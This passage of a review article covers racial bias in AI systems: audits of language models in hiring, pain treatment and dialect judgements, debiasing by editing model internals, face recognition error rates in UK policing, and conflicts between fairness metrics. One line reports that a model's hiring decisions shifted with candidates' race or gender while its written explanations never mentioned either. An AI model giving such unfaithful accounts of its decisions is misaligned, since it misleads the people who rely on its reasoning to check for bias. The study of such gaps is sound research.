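Medical audits have had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) tested 17 models that judged patients' pain and chose their treatment. The larger of its two studies made 1,386 comparisons by race and sex. About 69 of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less reassuring, because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage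 points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the model, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

All these audits used fairly simple prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, June 2025) showed that more realistic ones can change the result. With short prompts that told the model not to discriminate, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than 2 points. Karvonen and Marks then kept that instruction but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

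Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in the company description caused the gap, but it remained when they deleted those phrases. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the gap. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result does not show whether a company description would produce a gap in newer models too.

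### Writing in African American English

Hofmann and colleagues tested dialect by adapting a method from linguistics in which people hear the same speaker use two dialects and judge the speaker's character. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. A pair might contrast "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". The models then had to complete a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like. For each possible word, such as "lazy", the researchers compared its probability after the two versions:

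score = average of log(p(word | African American English) / p(word | standard English))

If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the word with the dialect.

When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When only the dialect hinted at race, the strongest associations included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of dialect speakers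 and 22.8% of standard English speakers. No real court would decide a case this way, so these figures measure an association and do not predict what would happen in practice.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models penalise any dialect or any non-standard grammar, and found that neither explanation adequately accounted for the results. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more dialect prejudice. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5's statements about African Americans much more positive than its predecessor's, but had no significant effect on the dialect associations.

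*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, June 2026), a follow-up study, found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The study measured effect size as the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models rated each tweet separately, standard English scored higher on being articulate, with effects of 0.59 to 0.69. When the models saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew, and DeepSeek-V3's effects rose by 52% on average. Recruiters who ask a model to rank candidates are asking for this kind of comparison. Labelling the dialects often made the bias worse, although Hofmann and colleagues had found that models describe African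 Americans more favourably when a prompt names them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (November 2026) found that models could recognise features of the dialect but overwhelmingly replied in mainstream English. This may not always be harmful, since some speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate them.

### Models that pass the explicit tests

Developers often check for stereotypes with question-answering benchmarks. The best known, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions, 6,880 of them about race or ethnicity, according to *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026). An ambiguous question might describe a Black man and a white man standing outside a shop, and the model has to say which one was planning to steal. The correct answer is "unknown". Other versions add the missing facts to test whether the model will give the right answer even when that answer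 goes against a stereotype.

*MASCRDM* (2026) gives the bias score for ambiguous questions as

100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

where r is the share of answers other than "unknown" that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 950 of 1,000 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 40 of the other 50. Then r is 0.8, and the score is 100 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 3, close to the ideal of 0. A model could reach 0 by learning to answer "unknown" to every such question, while keeping the same associations in other tasks.

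Bai, Wang and colleagues looked for those associations in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). Psychologists measure implicit bias by how quickly people pair groups with ideas. In the version for language models, as *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes it, researchers give the model two names and a list of words and ask which name goes with each word.

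GPT-4 had shown little or no bias on standard benchmarks such as BBQ, but Haq and Saldías report that the association test found significant bias in every category, with the strongest in race. Larger models tended to show more bias on this test. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (January 2025) found the same contrast in ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. However, a model can reproduce a stereotype when pairing words without using it to make a decision, such as rejecting an applicant.

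### Why the results point in different directions

Gao and colleagues attribute their results to differences between model generations. They argue that the 2023 model copied the bias in its pretraining text, that later training pushed models towards favouring minority candidates, and that better methods then brought them closer to neutral. The three OpenAI models in the table fit this account, but the study included only one model from 2023, and some other audits from that time do not fit. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists a 2023 audit in which Claude 2.0 favoured women and minorities, and three audits of GPT-3.5 alone that disagreed with one another.

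In July 2026, Lukk reported how 14 models handled requests for charitable help, and he attributed the differences in the results to the task. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants an average of 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When they ranked several requests together, they placed Asian claimants an average of 0.067 places lower than white claimants. When they divided $10,000 among identical requests under different names, nearly all the models split it equally almost every time. When the requests also told different stories, the average gap between white claimants and other groups, in either direction, grew from $36 to $121.

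The models may have split evenly because they treated the identical requests as a test of bias. But as Lukk acknowledges, an equal split is also the correct answer when only the names differ. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so a tie may have nothing to do with race. They did not find the reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending or medicine. When they reran Lukk's requests, the results went in the same directions as his but were too uncertain to confirm them.

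A test's results can also depend on how it signals race, because a name can suggest things besides race, such as income, education or country of birth. If the Black-associated names on a researcher's list also suggest poverty, a model that scores them lower may be reacting to class, and a name-swap audit alone cannot separate the effect of class from the effect of race.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, January 2026) compared four signals of a user's race: names, dialect, earlier chats and an explicit statement. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. Different lists of Black names changed the answers in almost identical ways, with a correlation of about 0.99. The effects of dialect correlated with those of the other signals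 at only about 0.49. Names and earlier chats produced little difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit statements often did. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the gap depended on the signal. A model that passes a name-swap audit may therefore still treat people differently by race when given text they wrote, such as a cover letter.

Adding more racial signals to a CV does not guarantee a clear result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (November 2026) gave each of 2,484 CVs a name, pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases for six ethnic groups and two genders. Five older models estimated average salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, while racial differences were less consistent. But when the researchers asked four models to identify the candidates' race, the models identified the white versions as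 white only 8% of the time, so the racial contrast was weaker than intended.

Some apparent racial bias is instability, meaning that a model's output changes with small, irrelevant edits. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models' summaries of CVs changed more often with race than with gender, but that the models that ranked applicants could be just as sensitive to edits unrelated to race or gender. Some chat models also react to the presence of any name. In July 2025, *Fairness Is Not Enough* found that one Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name.

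### What reduced the differences

The simplest remedy, telling the model not to discriminate, nearly eliminated the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's short prompts but failed once they added company details. Asking the model to reason before deciding removed the gap in one realistic setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (February 2026) found that, on association tests, reasoning reduced some biases but not others.

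Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models' internal calculations. As a model reads a CV, each layer of its network represents the text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then moved every new text to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

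v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If texts about white people average 4 along this direction and texts about Black people average 2, the edit sets every text's value along it to 3 and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The researchers made a similar edit for gender.

In the researchers' realistic prompts, this method kept racial gaps below 2.5 points and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that uses a closed model through a website cannot apply it. Finding the direction also requires racial data, which raises the question of whether race-aware correction is legal. The prompts were more realistic than most but left out parts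 of real hiring, such as detailed job descriptions.

Dialect bias has been harder to remove. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the gap grew for eight traits when the model compared them side by side. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) proposed reducing dialect bias with activation steering, another way of editing a model's internal calculations.

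### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Most of these tests assume that a model should ignore race. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a model should sometimes take it into account. For example, a model that describes an inflamed rash as red, whatever the patient's skin colour, treats everyone alike but gives people with dark skin a worse answer. The paper's own examples include the US military draft, which applies only to men, and the word "terrorist", which may do more harm as an insult to a Muslim than to a girl.

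The researchers wrote 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios. They separated questions of fact from questions of value because the two call for different remedies. They tested ten models and found that recognising relevant differences is a separate ability from avoiding stereotypes, and that existing methods for reducing bias can make it worse.

Many supposed racial differences are false. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents believed myths about biological differences between Black and white people, and another in which commercial models from 2023 repeated discredited ideas about race in medicine. Encouraging a model to recognize racial differences could bring back such errors unless the model can distinguish real differences from false ones.

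*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) suggested that models may already recognise the relevant differences. They may default to treating everyone the same when they have to identify a difference and decide what is fair in a single step. The researchers had models first identify which differences mattered and then make the decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for both at once.

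## Why can testing miss racial bias?

A test can miss racial bias if it averages results across groups, includes too few people from one group, relies on biased records, or takes place in conditions unlike real use. Often nobody has recorded the race of the people affected, and outsiders may see only part of the system. Much of the best evidence comes from face recognition, because testers usually know for certain whether two photographs show the same person.

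### What an average hides

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin tone. Microsoft's software was right 93.7% of the time overall, but nearly all its errors were on darker-skinned people.

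| Group | Share of photographs | Microsoft's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% |

The overall error rate is the average of the four group rates, weighted by each group's share of the photographs:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3%

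A different mix of photographs would change this figure even if the software stayed the same. If 90% of the faces were lighter-skinned, with equal numbers of men and women, the overall error rate would be about 2.1%, but the rate for darker-skinned women would still be 20.8%. The two existing test collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned.

Splitting the results by skin tone alone would also have hidden much of the problem, since the error rate for darker-skinned men and women together was about 13%. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

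### Too few people to tell

Reporting results by group creates a new difficulty, because some groups are small. Suppose a test includes 40 Black people and the system makes errors on four of them, a rate of 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 40) ≈ 0.093

or about nine points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. (This formula is crude when there are only four errors. An exact method gives about 3% to 24%.) If the same system made errors on 5% of 1,000 white people, the test could not tell whether its error rate for Black people was really twice as high or no higher at all. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 860 Black people, since halving a margin requires four times as many.

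A small test can also miss errors. If a system makes no errors on 60 people, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Adding more photographs of the same people improves a test less than adding more people, because software that gets a face wrong in one photograph is likely to get it wrong in the next.

### When the answer key is biased

Testers compare a model's predictions with answers they treat as correct. If those answers come from the same source as the training labels, they can share the labels' bias, and the test can miss it. The hospital program that predicted spending passed this kind of test because its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients.

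Suppose an employer has 100 Black and 100 white employees, and 50 in each group do good work. Supervisors give good ratings to all 50 of those white employees but only 30 of those Black employees. The employer tests two models against the supervisors' ratings. Model 1 reproduces the ratings exactly, while Model 2 correctly identifies everyone who does good work.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
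| True positive rate, white, by the ratings | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, Black, by the ratings | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, Black, by the ratings | 0% | 29% |
| True positive rate, Black, by actual work | 60% | 100% |

When the employer compares both models with the supervisors' ratings, Model 1 appears perfect, while Model 2 appears to wrongly select 20 of the 70 Black employees whom supervisors did not rate as good. The employer would probably choose Model 1, even though it overlooks two in five good Black workers. Testing the models on more employees would not help if the employer still relied on the same supervisors' ratings. The employer needs a measure of work that does not depend on those supervisors' opinions, such as reviews by people who do not know whose work they are judging.

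### How face matching fails

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports a match. A phone compares its user with one stored face, while a police search compares one photograph with a whole database. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

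The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Several algorithms developed in Asia showed no large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data played a part. In database searches, African American women had the highest false positive rates, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

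These results are out of date because developers have replaced most of the algorithms. The summary table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated on March 5, 2025, shows how both kinds of error vary by age, sex and race for each newer algorithm. A buyer can look up a particular product instead of relying on an industry average. But buyers do not always install the newest version. In slides that chart the falling error rates of one company's algorithms from 2017 to 2026, NIST's Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk.

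### The British police search tool

Police in the United Kingdom use face recognition to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, using pictures from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned a test of the software, which is made by Cognitec.

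The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. That rate is nearly the same for every group, but it does not cover searches for people who are not in the database. The next table shows how often those searches returned at least one false match.

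| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the rates for Black and white people shrinks from 39 percentage points to about 5, but the ratio between them grows from about 4 to well over 100. Someone reporting these results could make the bias look better or worse by choosing which measure to use. The ratio at 0.80 is very uncertain, because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 points, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

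At 0.90 the false positives disappear, but a racial gap in false negatives becomes visible. The software then found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people (83.0% for Black men).

The test included only 60 Black women, and their 9.9% false positive rate at 0.80 has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the laboratory had treated their roughly 590 searches as if each showed a different woman, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points, which is misleadingly precise. The test included only 24 volunteers of mixed or other backgrounds, and it has no separate results for them.

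Sample size also affects whether a system counts as fair. Under the laboratory's criteria, a system is equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference, so a biased system could pass because the test included too few people. At 0.85, for example, the laboratory did not find the differences in false positives significant, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. The criteria also accept a significant difference if it has no real consequence for the people concerned, and deciding that requires a judgement about how police use the results.

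A false match usually harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search picture. The software tends to return people of the same race and sex as the person in the picture, so the harm also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory estimated the false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if search pictures had the same mix of people as police arrests. Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, although they account for about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests. If each group were searched for equally often, Black women would make up 37%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of search pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

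### What police did about the threshold

The Home Office had the first findings in March 2024, the minister Jones (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Police*. Police chiefs learned of them that September, according to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The council reversed the order a month after issuing it.

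The fall from 56% to 14% reflects both fewer false matches and the loss of some true ones, since a higher threshold removes both. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the share of true matches found only slightly, from 99.0% to 97.4%. The loss in real searches was probably larger because street pictures tend to score lower, but the fall does not show how many of the missing leads would have been correct.

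The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office says in its summary that, at the setting police use, the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. The laboratory found a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, so police were probably using a setting at which false positives differed sharply by race.

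The Home Office argues that trained staff check every possible match and that investigators must find other evidence before they act. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results cannot show how well the checks work. American cases show that such checks can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

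The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. It has also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone.

### From the laboratory to the street

The laboratory's photographs were generally sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while security cameras often capture small, dark or blurred faces. In a review with the police inspectorate, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 Police Scotland searches of the national database. Many of the people sought may not have been in the database, but poor images also contributed to the low number. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the images collected from 2019 to 2024 were unusable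 for face recognition.

Image quality can affect racial groups differently. A badly lit picture may lose more detail from a dark face than from a light one, so a test on well-lit photographs could miss a gap in accuracy that appears on the street. US regulators investigating the pharmacy chain Rite Aid found that its facial recognition system produced more false positives in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities.

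The size of the database matters too. Suppose the chance of a false match in a single comparison is f, and the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false match in a database of N photographs is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If f, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is 1 in 10 million for Black people and 1 in 100 million for white people, a search of the 180,000 photographs in the test database gives a false match 1.8% of the time for Black people and 0.2% for white people. In a search of the national database's 19 million photographs at the same threshold, the figures are about 85% and 17%. The gap between the groups grows from less than two percentage points to 68. These figures do not predict the police system's actual error rates, because real comparisons are not independent and the national database, unlike the test database, does not have equal numbers from each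 group. But they show why a threshold that gives few false matches in a small test may give many in a large database.

### When nobody recorded race

The 401 volunteers stated their own ethnicity, but many organisations do not know the race of the people their systems assess. Chien and colleagues identified missing data on race or other protected groups as one of five obstacles in US legal actions over algorithms. Even NIST lacks race labels for much of its data. Its slides on database searches use country of birth to approximate ethnicity, which works poorly for countries with diverse populations.

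Analysts studying lending and employment often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to infer race from surname and address. The North Carolina voter data suggest that this method tends to label Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white.

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for a loan, and the lender approves 70% of the white applicants. Six hundred of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the lender approves 50% of them. The other 400 live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and BISG labels all of them white. The effect on the measured gap depends on how many of those 400 get loans.

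| | If 70% of the 400 get loans | If 40% of the 400 get loans |
|---|---|---|
| True approval rate, white | 70% | 70% |
| True approval rate, Black | 58% | 46% |
| True gap | 12 points | 24 points |
| Measured rate, "white" | 70% | 61% |
| Measured rate, "Black" | 50% | 50% |
| Measured gap | 20 points | 11 points |

The labelling mistakes are the same in both columns, but they inflate the measured gap in the first and shrink it in the second. In the first column, the 400 Black applicants mislabelled as white fare as well as white applicants, so leaving them out of the Black group makes that group look worse off than it is. In the second, they fare badly and pull down the measured white rate. A lender could therefore look better in the audit while treating Black applicants worse. Asking even a modest random sample of applicants to state their race would help an analyst find out whether the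 mistakes inflate or shrink the gap.

### What auditors can and cannot see

An outside auditor can send test cases to a system without inside access, as researchers do when they swap the names on CVs given to a language model. This can show that a name changes the answer, but not how many real applicants lost an interview because of their name. If the auditor sends the CVs to an employer instead, they cannot tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected them.

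An auditor who has an employer's decisions and the applicants' race can calculate selection rates, the main figures that New York City's audit law requires. But without the model's scores and input features, the auditor cannot tell whether a gap came from the model, the threshold or recruiters who overruled the model. An auditor who has the model but not the decisions can see what scores it gives, but not how anyone used them. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the hospital program's bias to what it was built to predict because they had unusually full access.

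Different people saw different parts of the British police system. The laboratory had the software but ran its own searches, so it could not follow what happened to people wrongly matched in real ones. The journalists had internal documents but not the current threshold. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO has since audited individual forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

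The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published on November 4, 2026, says the government will legislate for an independent body with powers to monitor police use of face recognition and enforce standards.

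## What do fairness metrics measure, and why do they conflict?

A fairness metric compares how a system treats different groups or individuals. Each common metric expresses a reasonable idea of equal treatment, but a system that meets one often fails another. When groups have different base rates, a system cannot meet some combinations of metrics at once. Researchers trying to define fairness for educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

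### Metrics that compare groups

In the formulas below, P(A | B) means the share of people in B who are also in A. The figures come from Screener A, the hypothetical hiring tool, and "good" again means good according to the employer's records.

Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates:

P(advanced | Black) = P(advanced | white)

Demographic parity requires a screener to advance the same percentage of applicants from each group, on the idea that each group should get its share of the opportunities. Screener A fails this test because it advances 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. The metric doesn't require knowing which applicants were good, which helps when those records are unreliable. But an employer could meet it by choosing carefully among white applicants and at random among Black applicants.

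Equalized odds asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(advanced | good, Black) = P(advanced | good, white)

P(advanced | not good, Black) = P(advanced | not good, white)

Equalized odds is meant to give people who would do the job equally well the same chance. Screener A fails this test because, although its true positive rates are equal, its false positive rate is 20% for white applicants and about 8.6% for Black applicants. Among applicants who would not do the job well, white applicants are therefore more than twice as likely as Black applicants to pass the screen.

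Predictive parity asks that those selected turn out well equally often. The share who do is called the positive predictive value (PPV):

P(good | advanced, Black) = P(good | advanced, white)

Under this metric, a decision should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Screener A passes because 80% of the applicants it advances in each group are good (240 of 300 Black applicants and 400 of 500 white applicants).

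Calibration makes a similar demand at every score s:

P(good | score s, Black) = P(good | score s, white)

Calibration is meant to let a recruiter interpret a score without knowing the applicant's race. A stricter version also requires a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the applicant is good. If Screener A's only two scores are "advance" and "reject", it is not calibrated, because 20% of the white applicants it rejects are good, compared with about 8.6% of the Black applicants.

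### Metrics that compare individuals

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires that similar people receive similar predictions, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) summarises it. For any two applicants x and y,

|P(x advances) − P(y advances)| ≤ d(x, y)

where d measures how much the two differ in ways that matter for the job. If d is 0.05, their chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The moral idea is to treat like cases alike. A strict threshold breaks this rule, because two almost identical applicants on either side of it get opposite decisions. A system that follows the rule has to decide borderline cases partly by chance.

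Choosing d, the measure of similarity, is the hard part. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that Dwork and colleagues did not specify how to measure similarity. If an employer measures it with biased ratings, the system can satisfy the formula and still treat equally able people differently.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, asks whether a person's chances would have been the same if that person had been of another race. For someone with features x and race r,

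P(advanced if Black | x, r) = P(advanced if white | x, r)

Counterfactual fairness requires that race not cause the decision. Name-swap audits test a narrow version of this. A full test needs a causal model of what else might have been different had the person been of another race, such as their school, neighbourhood or savings. Analysts who disagree about how race affects these things can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

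Even so, some philosophers prefer counterfactual tests because statistics may not reflect the role of past injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) describes two algorithms that both have unequal error rates but do not seem equally unfair. Screener A's totals can't show whether it satisfies individual or counterfactual fairness, because they contain no information about particular applicants.

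### Why the group metrics conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with an identity that links the base rate to the error rates. Suppose a group has n people and a base rate of p. The number of good people who advance is n × p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. The number of others who advance is n × (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the second number by the first gives

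(1 − PPV) / PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For Screener A, this yields the false positive rates calculated earlier:

White applicants: (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20

Black applicants: (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 ≈ 0.086

PPV and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, but the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too. If the employer changes its decisions for Black applicants to equalize the false positive rates, PPV or the true positive rate becomes unequal.

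| | Good / not good advanced | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 400 / 100 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Black applicants, Screener A | 240 / 60 | 30% | 80% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Black applicants, with equalized odds | 240 / 140 | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Black applicants, with demographic parity (best case) | 300 / 200 | 50% | 100% | 29% | 60% |

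*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Whenever both groups had the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives. Lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate to 0.30 raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, which matched the other group's.

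### When the metrics can all hold

If the base rates are equal, a useful system can satisfy all four group metrics, though it won't necessarily. If the base rates differ, only some combinations of these metrics are possible.

Equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold if the system never selects anyone who is not good. For example, it could advance 400 good white applicants, 240 good Black applicants and nobody else. It would still miss a fifth of the good applicants in each group, so it need not be perfect. (Both metrics can also hold in a perverse system that selects only people who are not good.)

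Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in any useful system. The selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so if both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

With equalized odds in the table, the gap is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, the difference between 50% and 38%. The gap disappears only if good applicants are no more likely to advance than the others. Bargh (2026) analyses this conflict in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and recommends comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity.

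Demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold for a yes-or-no decision. If the employer advances 300 people from each group, and 240 of the 300 are good in each case, the selection rates and the PPVs match. But the employer advances 80% of the good Black applicants and only 48% of the good white ones.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for risk scores. They considered three conditions: strict calibration, the same average score in both groups for people who have the predicted outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

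A short argument from Matsui Smola and Smola shows why. If a score is strictly calibrated, its average in each group equals the group's base rate. Let m₁ be the average score of good people and m₀ the average score of the others. Then in each group

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

difference in base rates = (difference in base rates) × (m₁ − m₀)

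If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every good person must score 1 and everyone else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the result also applies to scores that people assign.

Even a perfect predictor fails demographic parity when base rates differ between groups. A perfect version of Screener A would advance exactly the good applicants, who are 50% of one group and 30% of the other. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) makes the same point about error-free systems.

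### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the risk-scoring program for criminal defendants, made this conflict famous. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) described their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years, and counted scores above 4 out of 10 as higher risk.

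| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV (share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

A false positive is harmful in this case because a high score may lead a judge to keep someone in jail. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk.

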